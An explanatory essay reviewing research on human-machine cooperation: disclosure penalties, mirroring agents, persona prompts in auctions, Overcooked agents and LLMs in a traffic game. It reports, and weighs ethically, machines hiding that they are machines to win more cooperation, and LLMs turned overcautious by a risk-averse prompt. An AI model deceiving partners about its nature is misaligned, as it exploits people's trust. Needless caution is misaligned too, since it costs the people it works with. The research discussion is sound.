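The argument for copying human behaviour is that people have a lifetime's experience of other people, so they can predict a machine that behaves like one. On this argument, a predictable partner is easier to trust, and people who trust a machine should cooperate with it as much as they would with a person. The Block Dilemma gives the argument some support, since the silent robot's strategy was unlike anything people do and it was constantly in conflict with its partners.

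Blonski and colleagues tested the whole chain at once with 1,847 people, who each played ten series for money. Some played other people, some played the clone, and some played an *optimiser*, a program that had learned to earn as much as it could against the clone. Everyone knew which kind of partner they had. The researchers left out three practice series and looked mainly at the first move of each of the others.

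People cooperated most with other people, less with the clone, and least with the optimiser, whether a series had an 85%, 55% or 40% chance of continuing after each round. Human-like behaviour did not raise cooperation to the human level, at least when people knew their partner was a machine. The clone's lead over the optimiser counts in favour of copying, but participants had also read that the optimiser aimed to maximise its profit. That description alone could have made some of them less cooperative.

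*Exploiting the machine* (2026) reports a similar result from 346 students who played in April 2022. In the later repeated games, the students cooperated about 15 percentage points less with agents that were programmed to reproduce human choices and openly described as machines, even though they had expected these agents to cooperate.

The chain could have broken at any of its steps. The first is weaker than it looks, because people are familiar without being especially predictable. Blonski and colleagues compared their participants with a threshold from game theory. It uses two numbers, g for what a player gains by defecting on a cooperator and l for what a player loses by cooperating with a defector, both measured against the benefit of mutual cooperation. Cooperation should take hold if the chance δ that the series continues is at least

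δ* = (g + l) / (1 + g + l)

In their game g is 0.6 and l is 0.8, so the threshold δ* is about 58%. The threshold applies the idea of risk dominance from the stag hunt to a repeated game. At δ*, a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to defect throughout or to cooperate until the other player defects can expect the same payoff from either strategy.

Under the same payoffs, when the chance of continuing is 85%, a risk-neutral player needs at least 14% confidence that the partner is cooperative before opening with cooperation. The required confidence rises to 56% when the chance of continuing is 55%, and to 92% when it is 40%. A significant share of people cooperated even in the shorter series, where the threshold predicts defection. The optimiser's first moves followed the threshold exactly, although nobody had programmed it to and it had trained against a clone as erratic as the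 people it copied. The threshold also predicted human play better when people faced the optimiser than when they faced each other. So the optimiser, which behaved less like a person, was easier to predict than the clone. A clone reproduces the differences between people as well as their habits, and its partner can't tell which person the clone will imitate in the next series.

A designer could reduce the variation by making the machine always copy the most common choice. If 60% of people open with cooperation, the machine opens with cooperation every time. This makes it more predictable, but it does not behave like any particular person, and it loses the familiarity that was supposed to help people predict it.

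The third step fails more clearly. *Algorithm exploitation* (Deroy, 2021) reports nine experiments in which people played several social dilemmas with either a person or an AI agent. They cooperated less with the AI, and mistrust did not explain the difference. Yasseri and colleagues describe a possible imbalance of this kind, in which people expect a machine to cooperate but feel less obliged to cooperate in return.

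Trust alone can't secure cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, because a player gains most in any single round by defecting when the partner is sure to cooperate. People need another reason not to defect, such as guilt, concern for the partner or fear of retaliation. In the stag hunt, trust is enough. Copying human behaviour should therefore help more in tasks where people hesitate out of doubt than in tasks where they could gain by cheating. Both experiments with human-like agents used games of the second kind.

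Blonski and colleagues kept the programs' earnings in the research budget and did not tell participants where the money went. The researchers note that participants usually take this to mean that nobody gets it. As in the earlier sharing experiment, participants may then mind getting ahead of a clone much less than getting ahead of a person who made exactly the same moves, because only the person keeps the earnings. Paying the clone's earnings to a real person would show how much of the gap comes from this difference.

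Some machines have drawn as much cooperation as people do. In *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2022), about 60% to 80% of participants proposed cooperation, committed to it and carried it out when their partner consistently proposed it and kept its word. Whether the partner was a person or an AI made no difference. Anwar and Georgalos likewise found no penalty when people could chat with a language model before every round. Neither machine closely copied human behaviour, since people in such games often break their word. The fair persona from the Chinese experiment sometimes broke promises and still drew human levels of cooperation. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024), an earlier version of that study, treats this as a reason to give machines human imperfections. But all three machines could talk to their partners, unlike Blonski and colleagues'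 clone, so talk explains their success at least as well as any resemblance to people does.

### The cost of disclosure

If labelling a partner as a machine reduces cooperation, a designer could leave the label off. In *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues measured how much this would help. They had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with either a person or S++, the forerunner of S#. About half of each group were told truthfully whether their partner was a person or a program, and the rest were told the opposite.

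People cooperated about 10 percentage points less when they believed their partner was a program. This belief had no detectable effect on their first move, but it reduced cooperation in the second and third rounds, whatever the partner's earlier moves. People therefore seem to have responded less generously to the same moves when they thought a machine had made them.

The 180 people who played a human while believing it was a program had what amounts to a perfect copy, and they too cooperated less than people who knew their partner was human. (If their partners had been told the same thing about them, mutual wariness would have widened the gap, so the comparison isn't quite clean.)

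S++ kept its partners' cooperation steady over the 50 rounds, while cooperation declined between people who knew they were playing people. When S++ passed as human, it drew more cooperation than humans did. This advantage disappeared when partners were told they were playing a machine. The disclosed program eventually matched human pairs, but only because cooperation in those pairs had fallen so far. A machine that copied people faithfully would presumably reproduce this decline too. Even if nobody recognised it as a machine, it would only match people, in a game where a different kind of program could do better.

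The penalty can also reinforce itself. When people knew they were playing a program, they defected more, so S++ lowered its aspiration further and became less likely to try for mutual cooperation. A clone of people who reciprocate would probably react similarly, by defecting on those who defect on it.

As an honest remedy, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told another 190 people that their partner was a bot and that data suggested people were better off treating it as if it were human. They behaved essentially like people who had not received the advice. The advice was good in this game, since people who cooperated more also earned more, but one sentence before play may be easy to ignore.

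A machine may lose cooperation in two separate ways, through its label and through its behaviour. That would reconcile this result with the Block Dilemma, where S# fought with people even though they did not know it was a program. In the prisoner's dilemma, S++ initially aimed for the equal outcome that most people would want, so the label was its main handicap. In the Block Dilemma, S# held out for the best set every round, and hiding that it was a program did not change this behaviour. A label effect of 10 percentage points could still have gone unnoticed there.

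Blonski and colleagues' ranking fits the same account. People had neither handicap. The clone was labelled as a machine, and the optimiser had both that label and a strategy built for its own profit. A good copy can remove the handicap of strange behaviour, but the label remains unless the designer hides it, in which case the machine relies on deceiving its partner.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues consider whether people might accept machines that pass as human. A machine can't ask its partner for permission to do so, because asking would reveal that it is a machine. People would have to agree on a policy in advance, knowing that some of their later partners would mislead them. The researchers compare this with orchestras that audition musicians out of sight of the jury, so that prejudice doesn't lead them to reject a good player. They note that a blind audition is also fairer to the musician,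 whereas a hidden machine gains efficiency by showing less respect for the person it deceives. There is more reason to hide a machine that copies human behaviour than other machines, since much of its appeal depends on people responding to it as they would to one another.

### Agents that mirror the player

A machine that mirrors its partner does not need to pass as human. People who know their partner is a machine still have a reason to cooperate, because the machine will cooperate if they do. Hintze and Adami (2024) simulated this in groups of five in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, which was published in *npj Complexity* in 2026.

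In a *public goods game*, each player either puts $1 into a pool or keeps it. The pool is multiplied by a factor r and shared equally among all players, including those who kept their dollar. In a group of five with r = 3, each dollar contributed gives every player 60 cents. A player therefore loses 40 cents by contributing, although each would gain $2 if all five contributed. A player recovers the full dollar from their own contribution only if r is at least 5.

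Each simulated player had some probability of contributing. Players with higher scores left more descendants in the next generation, and a few descendants had a new, random probability. The model ran with 1,024 players for 10,000 generations, and the researchers repeated each condition 100 times. They replaced a share ρ of each player's neighbours with artificial agents and tried three policies for the agents.

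In the first case, the agents always contributed. The players' own contributions did not change, because a player still got back only r/5 of each dollar they contributed, however many others contributed. Total contributions rose by no more than the amount the agents put in.

In the second, each player controlled how often the agents around them contributed. The players evolved to make the agents contribute while contributing less themselves. The agents bore the cost of their own contributions, so the players lost nothing by making them contribute.

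In the third, the agents contributed with the same probability as the player they surrounded. A player with k neighbours who decided to pay could now expect ρk agents to pay as well, and the decision brought back r(1 + ρk)/(k + 1) for each dollar. Contributing therefore pays when

r ≥ (k + 1) / (ρk + 1)

| Share of neighbours that mirror the player | Lowest r at which contributing pays, in a group of five |
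|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| A quarter | 2.5 |
| Half | 1.67 |
| Three quarters | 1.25 |
| All | 1 |

The simulated players began to contribute at about the values the formula gives.

These agents match the player's decision in the same round, which is faster than any real machine could react. Suppose they play tit-for-tat instead, copying the player's previous move, and the game continues with probability δ. The extra contributions then arrive one round late, if at all, and the condition becomes r ≥ (k + 1)/(δρk + 1). When half the neighbours are agents and δ is 50%, the threshold is 2.5 instead of 1.67. When the players never meet again, it goes back to 5.

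Mirroring is of limited use in traffic because it requires knowing how strangers have behaved elsewhere. Hintze and Adami give the example of self-driving cars that let other drivers merge when no law requires it. A car that did this only for courteous drivers would need some record of their past conduct. Mirroring is easier in a workplace or a household, where the machine meets the same people every day.

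The simulation makes a good case that, under the incentives it models, agents who always contribute give a self-interested player no new reason to contribute, while mirroring agents do. Because it had no human subjects, it can't show how strongly people would respond to either kind of agent. *Can AI make society less selfish?*, Michigan State University's announcement of the study (Kish, 2026), describes agents that "override natural human greed", but the selfish players were simulated. *How artificial intelligence can reduce selfish behavior and reshape society*, in The Brighter Side of News, reports the researchers' caution that the results do not carry over directly to real settings.

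The ranking of the policies depends on that missing response. If half of a population are agents and the people contribute 40% of the time whatever the agents do, agents that always contribute raise the overall rate to 70%, while mirroring agents leave it at 40%. Mirroring does better only if it gets people to contribute more than 70% of the time. In the simulation it does so easily, because selection favours whatever earns most. Real people might respond less to mirroring. Unlike the simulated players, they might also respond to agents that always contribute, since many people give more when they see others giving.

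Different assumptions lead to different advice about how many agents to use. Hintze and Adami find that more mirroring agents are always better. Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, place agents at random in a social network and find that cooperation is highest at an intermediate share of agents. The two models differ in several ways, so they don't contradict each other, but a designer who had read only one of the papers would be too confident in its answer.

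Mirroring also has drawbacks in any single encounter. Mirroring agents copy defection as readily as cooperation, and they can misread a partner. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one mistakes a contribution for a defection, it retaliates, the other retaliates in the next round, and they keep punishing each other in turn until a second mistake stops them. Hintze and Adami assume that their agents always read the player correctly, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

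### Copying a trait by name

A different danger with persona prompts is that the machine adopts the vocabulary of a human trait but not the behaviour that goes with it. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) report a clear case, which they found while studying how language models bid in auctions and rank schools. They chose tasks with a known best strategy to make mistakes easy to measure.

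In the auction, three bidders each learned what an item was worth to them, between $0 and $49, and submitted a sealed bid. The highest bidder won but paid only the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you, whatever the others do. Suppose it is worth $30 to a bidder who offers $25 to be careful. If the highest rival bid is $20, the bidder wins and pays $20, the same as with a bid of $30. If the highest rival bid is $35, the bidder loses the auction either way. If it is $27, the careful bidder misses a gain of $3. Bidding lower never prevents the bidder from losing money, so a risk-averse bidder has as much reason to bid $30 as anyone else.

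Zhu and colleagues gave four models the persona of a risk-averse person who would pay only $4 for a coin toss that paid $10 or nothing. On average, the models bid $2.67 below the item's value without a persona and $4.71 below with it. All four models bid further below value with the persona, but four is a small sample, and the effect was not significant in the researchers' strictest test.

The second task was a matching procedure in which four students rank four schools. A student rejected by one school moves on to their next choice with no loss of priority, so a truthful ranking is always best. A student who puts a less popular school first to be safe gains no protection and can lose their favourite. The risk-averse persona raised the share of school pairs in the wrong order from 4.2% to 18.8%. A ranking of four schools contains six pairs, so mistakes rose from about one in every four rankings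 to slightly more than one per ranking.

The bids don't match how people behave either. People tend to bid too much in this kind of auction, and the persona pushed the models further in the opposite direction. The models may have treated the auction as one in which winners pay their own bid, since their written plans often involved bidding just under the item's value to keep a profit. But caution should raise bids in that kind of auction, because a higher bid makes losing less likely. With three similar bidders and evenly spread values, the standard solution for an item worth $30 is a bid of $20 for a risk-neutral bidder and $24 for one with the square-root utility used earlier for the stag hunt.

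So the lower bids don't follow from risk aversion under either set of rules. They look more like the result of the models associating caution with small numbers. The models wrote short plans before bidding, and the share that mentioned risk rose from 29% to 99%, partly because the plans repeated the prompt. Zhu and colleagues note that such results don't show what the models understood, and this association is only one possible explanation.

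A person's risk aversion changes their choices only when they can trade expected payoff for certainty. The risk-averse persona changed the models' choices when no such trade was available. The other personas had side effects too. The risk-neutral one improved the bids but increased mistakes in the rankings, and the risk-seeking one led Claude 3.5 Haiku to bid $8.40 too much on average.

All four models were old by the time the study appeared, and Zhu and colleagues had picked them because they still made mistakes. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, bid within a few cents of the item's value when they had no persona, but wording could still mislead them. Given a different description of the same payment rule, Claude Sonnet 5 missed the correct bid by an average of $8.70, often because it had worked out the best strategy for the wrong type of auction.

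Before relying on a cautious persona in a cooperative task, a designer can test whether it responds to risk as a cautious person does. In the stag hunt described earlier, a cautious person may refuse to join a partner they are 80% sure of. If they can see that the partner has already joined, the same person joins at once, because joining now guarantees 10 points and refusing guarantees only 7. A machine that has copied the function of caution would do the same. If it has only learned to associate caution with refusing, it might refuse in both cases and leave a partner who has already joined with nothing.

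## Machines that optimise around human behaviour

A machine that adapts does not have to share its partner's caution, but it does have to predict it.

### Predictions and best replies

An adapting machine needs a *partner model*, which gives the probability P(b | h) that the partner will take action b after the history of play h. The machine's *best reply* is the action a with the highest expected payoff under that model:

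choose a to maximise Σ_b P(b | h) × u(a, b)

Here u(a, b) is the payoff when the machine does a and the partner does b. In the stag hunt, joining pays 10 points if the partner also joins and nothing otherwise, while playing safe always pays 7. The best reply is to join if the model's predicted chance of the partner joining is 90%, and to play safe if it is 60%. The designer decides whether u counts the machine's own points or the pair's total.

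The probabilities can come from a model trained to imitate human players. The machine then practises with this model, which is not used as the machine itself. A designer can also assume a formula for how people choose and estimate its parameters from what the human partner does.

The partner's risk attitude is one such parameter. Suppose a machine starts with equal probabilities that its partner is risk-neutral or has square-root utility, which makes them more cautious. The partner then chooses between a sure 4 points and a coin toss for 10 or nothing. The toss is worth 5 points to a risk-neutral person but only 2.5 to a cautious one. If people pick the option they prefer 80% of the time, one choice of the sure points raises the probability that the partner is cautious from 50% to 80%, and a second raises it to 94%. The machine can then predict that this partner probably needs 84% confidence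 before joining a stag hunt, rather than the 70% a risk-neutral partner would need, but it still has to estimate how confident the partner is.

### Learning to cook with people

Programs that play games well have often learned by *self-play*, practising against copies of themselves. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) showed in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* why this works badly for cooperation. In a competitive game, a program that expects perfect play loses nothing when a person makes a mistake. In one of their examples, it expects 3 points but gets 7 because the person chooses the wrong move. In the cooperative version, it aims for a joint payoff of 8, but the person again chooses the wrong move and both get 1.

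They tested this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it on a dish and serve it, and every soup earns the team 20 points. Much of the difficulty is in dividing the work. Suppose the quickest plan is for the person to add an onion while the machine serves the soup that is ready, but the person is standing near the dishes and is about to fetch one. A machine that expects the person to follow the quickest plan will go for a dish as well.

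Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people for each of five kitchens, split the recordings in two, and trained a clone on each half. An adapting agent trained with one clone and was tested with the other, which stood in for a new person.

The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves and far worse with the stand-in. They struggled to match even the practice clone when it played as a cook. The adapting agent did better than both, even though it relied on a crude model of people. This is a fairly direct comparison of copying people with adapting to them. The results with real people were similar but weaker. The adapting agent beat the self-play agents in most kitchens, significantly so in some.

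In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) repeated part of this with current tools. Their self-play agent delivered about 7.5 dishes a round with a copy of itself and substantially fewer with people. After exclusions, the results covered 23 people who played 20 rounds with the agent and 18 pairs of people who played together. The human pairs improved steadily, while the scores of people playing with the agent did not change significantly. McDonald and Gonzalez think the agent did so much of the work that it hid what people were learning. The agent also could not learn, so any improvement had to come from the person. People made a growing share of the deliveries as the rounds went on, but the total stayed about the same. The test used one kitchen, and they present it as a demonstration of their software.

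Newer agents try to recognise what kind of partner they have. Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, built one with two layers. The upper layer uses the partner's behaviour to pick one of five or six skills, and the lower layer carries out that skill step by step. During training, the lower layer earned extra reward for making the skills different from one another, because otherwise they tend to become the same. The agent trained with 16 programs of varied style and ability, without any human data.

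Twenty-four people then played with this agent and an earlier one, HiPT, in random order. Both agents had also played with a clone of human players, so comparing the results shows how well a clone predicts results with people.

| Kitchen | HiPT with clone | HiPT with people | New agent with clone | New agent with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 93 | 80 | 149 | 118 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 66 | 136 | 124 | 198 |
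| Coordination Ring | 78 | 46 | 97 | 60 |
| Counter Circuit | 35 | 40 | 44 | 63 |
| Forced Coordination | 25 | 20 | 35 | 35 |

When paired with people, the new agent scored 30% to 75% more than HiPT. The paper's text gives 22% to 47%, which does not match its own figures. The 75% comes from Forced Coordination, where the difference is less than one soup. Ahmad and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores. The study shows that the agent improved on HiPT, but it did not include pairs of people, so it does not show that the agent is as good a partner as a person.

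In every kitchen, the clone correctly predicted which agent would do better with people, but it predicted their scores poorly. Both agents scored highest in Cramped Room with the clone, but in Asymmetric Advantages with people. A designer could reasonably use a clone to choose between two agents, but not to predict how well either will do.

Both cooks in *Overcooked* receive the same reward, so neither can resent the other's share. The experiments show that a partner model helps two parties divide work, but they do not test whether it helps when the efficient plan leaves one of them with less.

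### Staying close to human play

A machine's best reply to human behaviour can look strange to the person working with it. For example, a machine might swerve around its partner to save a second, and the partner might stop abruptly. The designer can limit this by penalising the machine for behaving unlike people.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, give a precise version. Let τ(a) be the probability that a person would take action a, according to a clone, and let π(a) be the probability that the machine takes it. The machine maximises

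Σ_a π(a) u(a) − λ Σ_a π(a) log(π(a) / τ(a))

where u(a) is now the expected payoff of a against the partner model. The first sum is the machine's expected payoff. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the machine behaves exactly as people do and grows as the two drift apart. The number λ sets the price of each unit of that distance.

If the partner's behaviour is fixed, the solution is short. At the best π, the machine cannot gain by shifting a little probability from one action to another, so u(a) − λ log(π(a) / τ(a)) must be the same for every action. Rearranging gives

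π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(u(a) / λ)

The machine starts from the human probability of each action and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the action's value.

Suppose people join a stag hunt with a stranger 20% of the time, and the machine has reason to think this partner will join with 90% probability. Joining is then worth 9 and the safe option 7. With λ = 2, the weight on joining is 0.2 × exp(4.5) ≈ 18.0 and the weight on the safe option is 0.8 × exp(3.5) ≈ 26.5. The machine therefore joins with probability 18.0 / 44.5, or about 40%.

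| λ | Chance that the machine joins | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 20% | 7.40 |
| 10 | 23% | 7.47 |
| 2 | 40% | 7.81 |
| 1 | 65% | 8.30 |
| 0.5 | 93% | 8.86 |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 9.00 |

The machine approaches a copy of people in general as λ grows, and a pure best reply as λ shrinks. In between, λ sets how much an action must gain before the machine departs from human habit. Every λ points of advantage multiply the odds of the better action by about 2.7. λ is in the same units as the payoffs, so if each point is worth ten cents, a value chosen for a game scored in points would be ten times too small for the same game scored in cents.

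The rule gives zero probability, at every λ, to any action that people never take. None of the ten silent pairs in the Block Dilemma took turns with the squares, so a machine anchored to their play might never take turns either, however much it would gain. In practice a clone gives almost every action some small probability, but the machine needs a low λ to choose a rare action often. If people joined the stag hunt only 1% of the time, λ would have to fall to about 0.44 before the machine joined half the time.

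λ also treats all human habits alike. Jacob and colleagues mention a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which should follow the convention that human drivers use even if it has worked out another one in self-play. A high λ protects that convention, but it equally protects any mistake that drivers usually make. And λ does nothing about fairness by itself. If u counts only the machine's points, lowering λ makes the machine greedier as well as more efficient.

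### Stronger and more human at once

Jacob and colleagues found that, up to a point, a program can play better without playing less like a person. They took clones of human chess and Go players and added search, in which the program looks ahead before moving but favours moves that people would make. (The search solves a slightly different version of the problem above, with a setting that acts much like λ.) A clone of chess players rated around 1900 predicted 53.2% of such players' moves without search and 54.3% with a moderate amount. When the payoff counted for more, accuracy fell to 52.4%. With some settings, the program with search beat the plain clone in more than 90% of games and also predicted people's moves better.

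This is probably because good players also look ahead, which a clone that only reacts to the position doesn't do. The gain was largest for the strongest players and almost zero for the weakest. Something similar could happen in a cooperative task if people's choices come partly from planning. But if people choose the safe option out of caution, more planning would make the machine behave less like them.

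Chess and Go are purely competitive, and the researchers did not test those programs against people. They also report good results in *Diplomacy*, where players form and break alliances, and in the cooperative card game *Hanabi*, but again they measured only how well the programs predicted moves and how well they played against or alongside other programs.

The stag hunt shows why a good score on both measures might not be enough. A machine with λ = 2 joins 40% of the time, but a risk-neutral partner needs to be 70% confident that the machine will join before joining too. A partner who at first joined 90% of the time would have good reason to stop after a few rounds, and the 9 points in the calculation would be lost. To keep that partner, the machine has to join more than 70% of the time, which requires a λ below about 0.9. A partner with square-root utility requires a λ below about 0.66.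 In this game, a machine halfway between human habit and the best reply is a worse partner than one openly committed to joining.

Jacob and colleagues' method addresses part of this problem for games in which everyone moves at once. It computes all the players' behaviour together, until each player's choices are best given what the others do and the penalty for departing from human habit. This accounts for the feedback only if the real partner behaves like the player in the calculation.

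### A pedestrian and a car

In July 2026, Yang, Liu and colleagues tried a different way to keep machines close to human behaviour while having them do better than people usually do. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, they compared people's successful traffic encounters with their failed ones and turned the differences into instructions for language models.

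One player controlled a pedestrian and the other a car, on straight paths that crossed. The players could only speed up or slow down, and a trial lasted about six seconds. Each player started with 50 points and lost some for every moment spent changing speed. Whoever crossed first gained 50. A collision wiped out both scores, then took 100 points from the car and 150 from the pedestrian. The pair's total could therefore range from −250, after a collision, to 150, if one player went first and neither changed speed.

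Ninety-six people played in groups of three, which produced 3,456 trials between two people. In each trial the third person was paired with a simple program, and nobody knew whether their partner was a person or a program. Yang and colleagues sorted the trials by the pair's total and by who crossed first, and grouped the collisions separately. They compared the groups and drew three principles.

*Outcome predictability* means that both players can soon tell how the encounter will end. The researchers trained a network on the human trials to estimate, at each moment, the probabilities that the pedestrian goes first, that the car goes first, or that they collide. They measured uncertainty with the entropy of these probabilities:

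h = −Σ_i p_i log₂ p_i

The entropy, h, is about 1.58 if all three outcomes are equally likely, and about 0.57 if one has a 90% chance and the others 5% each. In good trials it fell quickly, and in collisions it stayed high almost to the end. Adding up the entropy over the trial gave a threshold of 5.27, equal to about 3.3 seconds of complete uncertainty, above which an agent should act decisively.

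*Value alignment* means that one player claims priority while the other yields. The researchers measure it by giving each player an angle from 0° (complete self-interest) to 90° (complete altruism). In good trials, the two angles added up to about 90°. The sum is lower if both players push ahead and higher if both hold back. The researchers calculate each angle from the player's current and past speed, so it describes behaviour and not motive, and a slow player counts as altruistic even if they are only hesitating.

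*Advantage awareness* means respecting who is better placed to go first. Advantage was measured by each side's head start in position and speed, and by the different penalties for a collision. People usually let the better-placed player through. When neither had a head start, the car was more likely to go first.

### How the language models drove

Yang and colleagues tested small, fast versions of five language models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-Mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Even these were too slow to play live, so each model replaced one player for two seconds at 6,924 moments in the recorded trials. The other player followed the recorded path and could not react. The prediction network then estimated how likely a collision was and how likely the model's side was to go first.

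With a plain description of the task, three models were more likely to collide than people were, but no more likely to go first. ByteDance's Doubao was more likely than people to collide and to go first, and GPT was less likely to do either. Another prompt told the models to adapt in the simplest way, by predicting the other player's movement before choosing a speed, but it hardly changed what they did. Asking a model for a prediction evidently doesn't give it a good one, and in a two-second test against a player who can't respond, a prediction has little chance to help.

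A prompt that made the models risk-averse reduced collisions, but all five became overcautious and went first less often than people. Llama-4-Maverick slowed down in 57% of cases, up from 39%. The prompt with the three principles came closest to a human balance. For DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama, the estimated risk of a collision fell below the human level while the chance of going first stayed the same.

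For a live test, the researchers trained small networks to reproduce DeepSeek's decisions under each of the four prompts. Twenty-four new people played 72 trials each, believing they were in the same arrangement as the first group, where most partners were people. The average total with the norm-informed network was nearly four times that with the plain network, 43% higher than that of human pairs, 51% higher than with the network told to predict first, and 12% higher than with the risk-averse network. People earned more with the norm-informed network (68 points a trial) than with any of the others, so its gains did not come at their expense.

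### What the fourfold gain measures

The plain version is a weak baseline. Its prompt gave the model only positions, speeds and arrival times, while the norm-informed model also received the running entropy, both angles, and advice on when to accelerate and when to give way. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the principles from that of the extra information. A model given the same figures without the advice would have been a more informative baseline. So would a model told to maximise the pair's total score, because the headline result is about that total and all four prompts told the model to maximise its own score.

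Yang and colleagues also trained two agents by trial and error, one rewarded only for its own results and the other also for following the principles. The second did better in matches between programs, but its rewards also counted the other player's welfare and put twice the weight on avoiding collisions, so these results can't isolate the effect of the principles either.

The scoring rule enlarges the differences. According to the published individual scores, participants in the first experiment averaged about 41 points a trial when playing with other people, or 83 for a pair. The norm-informed network and its partner must have made about 119, and the plain network and its partner about 30. A collision lowers a typical score of 119 to −250, a loss of nearly 370 points, so preventing one collision in every ten trials would be enough to explain the whole lead over human pairs. The fourfold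 ratio between the two networks' scores also depends on where the scale starts. If every pair had received another 100 points a trial, the same behaviour would have given the norm-informed network and its partner 1.7 times the score of the plain network and its partner, and a 20% lead over human pairs.

Human pairs are a weak comparison in another way. The researchers paid participants by their rank, so a player had nothing to gain from a high total as such and could even benefit from a partner's low score. Paying pairs for their joint total would show how well people coordinate when they are trying to. As it is, the risk-averse network also beat human pairs, by about 28%. In a game where collisions are this expensive, most of the improvement was available to a machine that was merely careful. (That network was less timid than its name suggests. DeepSeek under the risk-averse prompt slowed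 down about as often as under the norm prompt, and differed mainly in speeding up half as often.)

The task leaves out steering, eye contact, other traffic and real danger. The norm prompt also turns a difference in power into advice. Under it, the car was supposed to be more assertive because it would lose less in a collision, and the pedestrian was supposed to yield. People in the experiment did behave that way, and this may raise the pair's total, but many pedestrians would think it unfair that the car goes first because they have more to lose. The study supports a narrower claim than its headline figures suggest. A machine can coordinate better than a typical human pair if it follows the pattern of people's best encounters, at least in a short game with a large penalty for collisions.

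### When the partner is unlike the model

All these methods depend on a model of people, and such models fail when people do something that isn't in the data. When Carroll and colleagues gave a planning program an inaccurate clone as its partner model, it sometimes did much worse than a program with no human model, because the two cooks got stuck. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who disliked onions and used only tomatoes. The agent had trained with a range of programs but no people. It added onions to the pot anyway, which made the soups worthless.

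Training with a wider range of partners, as Ahmad and colleagues did, helps. But the agent in the tomato example had also practised with a varied group, and none of its partners had a preference about which vegetable went into the soup. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports a test in which 25 people played with four agents. Only the agent trained to handle several conventions beat the average score with an expert human partner, and the evidence for that was borderline (p = 0.045).

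Another reply is that the machine can check its model as it goes. If the model gives a partner a 90% chance of joining each time, the chance of three refusals in a row is one in a thousand. After three refusals, the machine can relearn how this partner behaves, or choose an action that does little harm whatever the partner does. Raising λ is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because the clone that the machine falls back on comes from the same data as the model that failed.

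People also change their behaviour in response to the machine. In McDonald and Gonzalez's experiment, participants gradually took on a different share of the work when their partner was an agent. Carroll and colleagues trained their clones on games between people, which don't capture this kind of change. Data from people playing with the machine would capture it, but only until the designer updates the machine and people adjust again.

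### Best replies that keep people cautious

Even an accurate model of a partner can leave both players worse off. If a partner has a 20% chance of joining the stag hunt, joining earns the machine 2 points on average, so its best reply is the safe option, which earns 7. The partner sees the machine play safe and has even less reason to join next time. Both then predict each other correctly and earn 7 points a round when they could have earned 10. The model will also keep fitting the data, because the data include no rounds in which the machine joined. A policy that stays close to human play has the same problem, since joining is both unusual and, on these figures, unprofitable.

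This failure arises because the machine looks only one round ahead when it chooses its best reply. Suppose the partner either always joins or never does, and the 20% is the chance that they always join. Joining in the first round loses the machine 5 points on average compared with playing safe. If the partner always joins, the machine gains 3 extra points in every later round. The expected gain is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 points for each later round, so over ten rounds the total gain exceeds the initial loss. A machine that maximises the pair's total should try joining sooner.

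The calculation still assumes that the partner's behaviour is fixed. Many people who start with the safe option would presumably join after seeing the machine do so once or twice, which would make the attempt more worthwhile, and a message announcing the plan could help further. To account for this, the partner model has to predict how people respond when a machine joins even though they have given it no reason to. Records of cautious people playing with one another contain little evidence about this, so the machine would have to collect it by sometimes joining when it predicts that its partner will refuse.

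## Machines that bring people to a more efficient plan

A machine that leads keeps aiming for the joint option even when it predicts that its partner will play safe, and it tries to address the partner's reasons for doing so. In the stag hunt, a partner may not have noticed that the joint option yields more, may doubt that the machine will join, or may suspect that the machine does not expect them to join. If the plan involves unequal shares, they may also fear that their turn to get the larger share will never come.

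### The means of leading

The easiest way for a machine to bring people to a more efficient plan is to point it out. In the stag hunt, the machine only has to say that both players get 10 points instead of 7 if both hunt the stag. A round of the Block Dilemma involves six choices of blocks, and few people would want to hear them all listed. According to Crandall and colleagues, S# names exact moves in simple games but uses phrases such as "Let's cooperate" in complicated ones, where the partner has to work out the details.

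Economists call such messages *cheap talk*, because sending them doesn't change the payoffs and nothing enforces them. In the standard theory, which *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) summarises, cheap talk can be uninformative, but it can also inform when the players' interests are close enough, as they are in the stag hunt. A machine that will play safe gets 7 points whatever its partner does, so it gains nothing by falsely saying it will join. If playing safe gave 8 points whenever the partner joined, the machine would gain by persuading its partner to join, and a sensible partner would trust its message less.

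A plan that both players know can still fail if neither is sure that the other knows it. A partner who has read the machine's message but can't reply may expect the machine to play safe because it got no answer. A screen that shows both players the plan and both acceptances removes this doubt. The machine can also promise to join in regardless of the partner's reply, so the partner doesn't have to guess what the machine expects of them.

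The players can also agree on who goes first. If the machine joins first and the person can see it, the person takes no risk by following. When players take turns getting the larger share, agreeing on the order prevents conflicts over whose turn it is.

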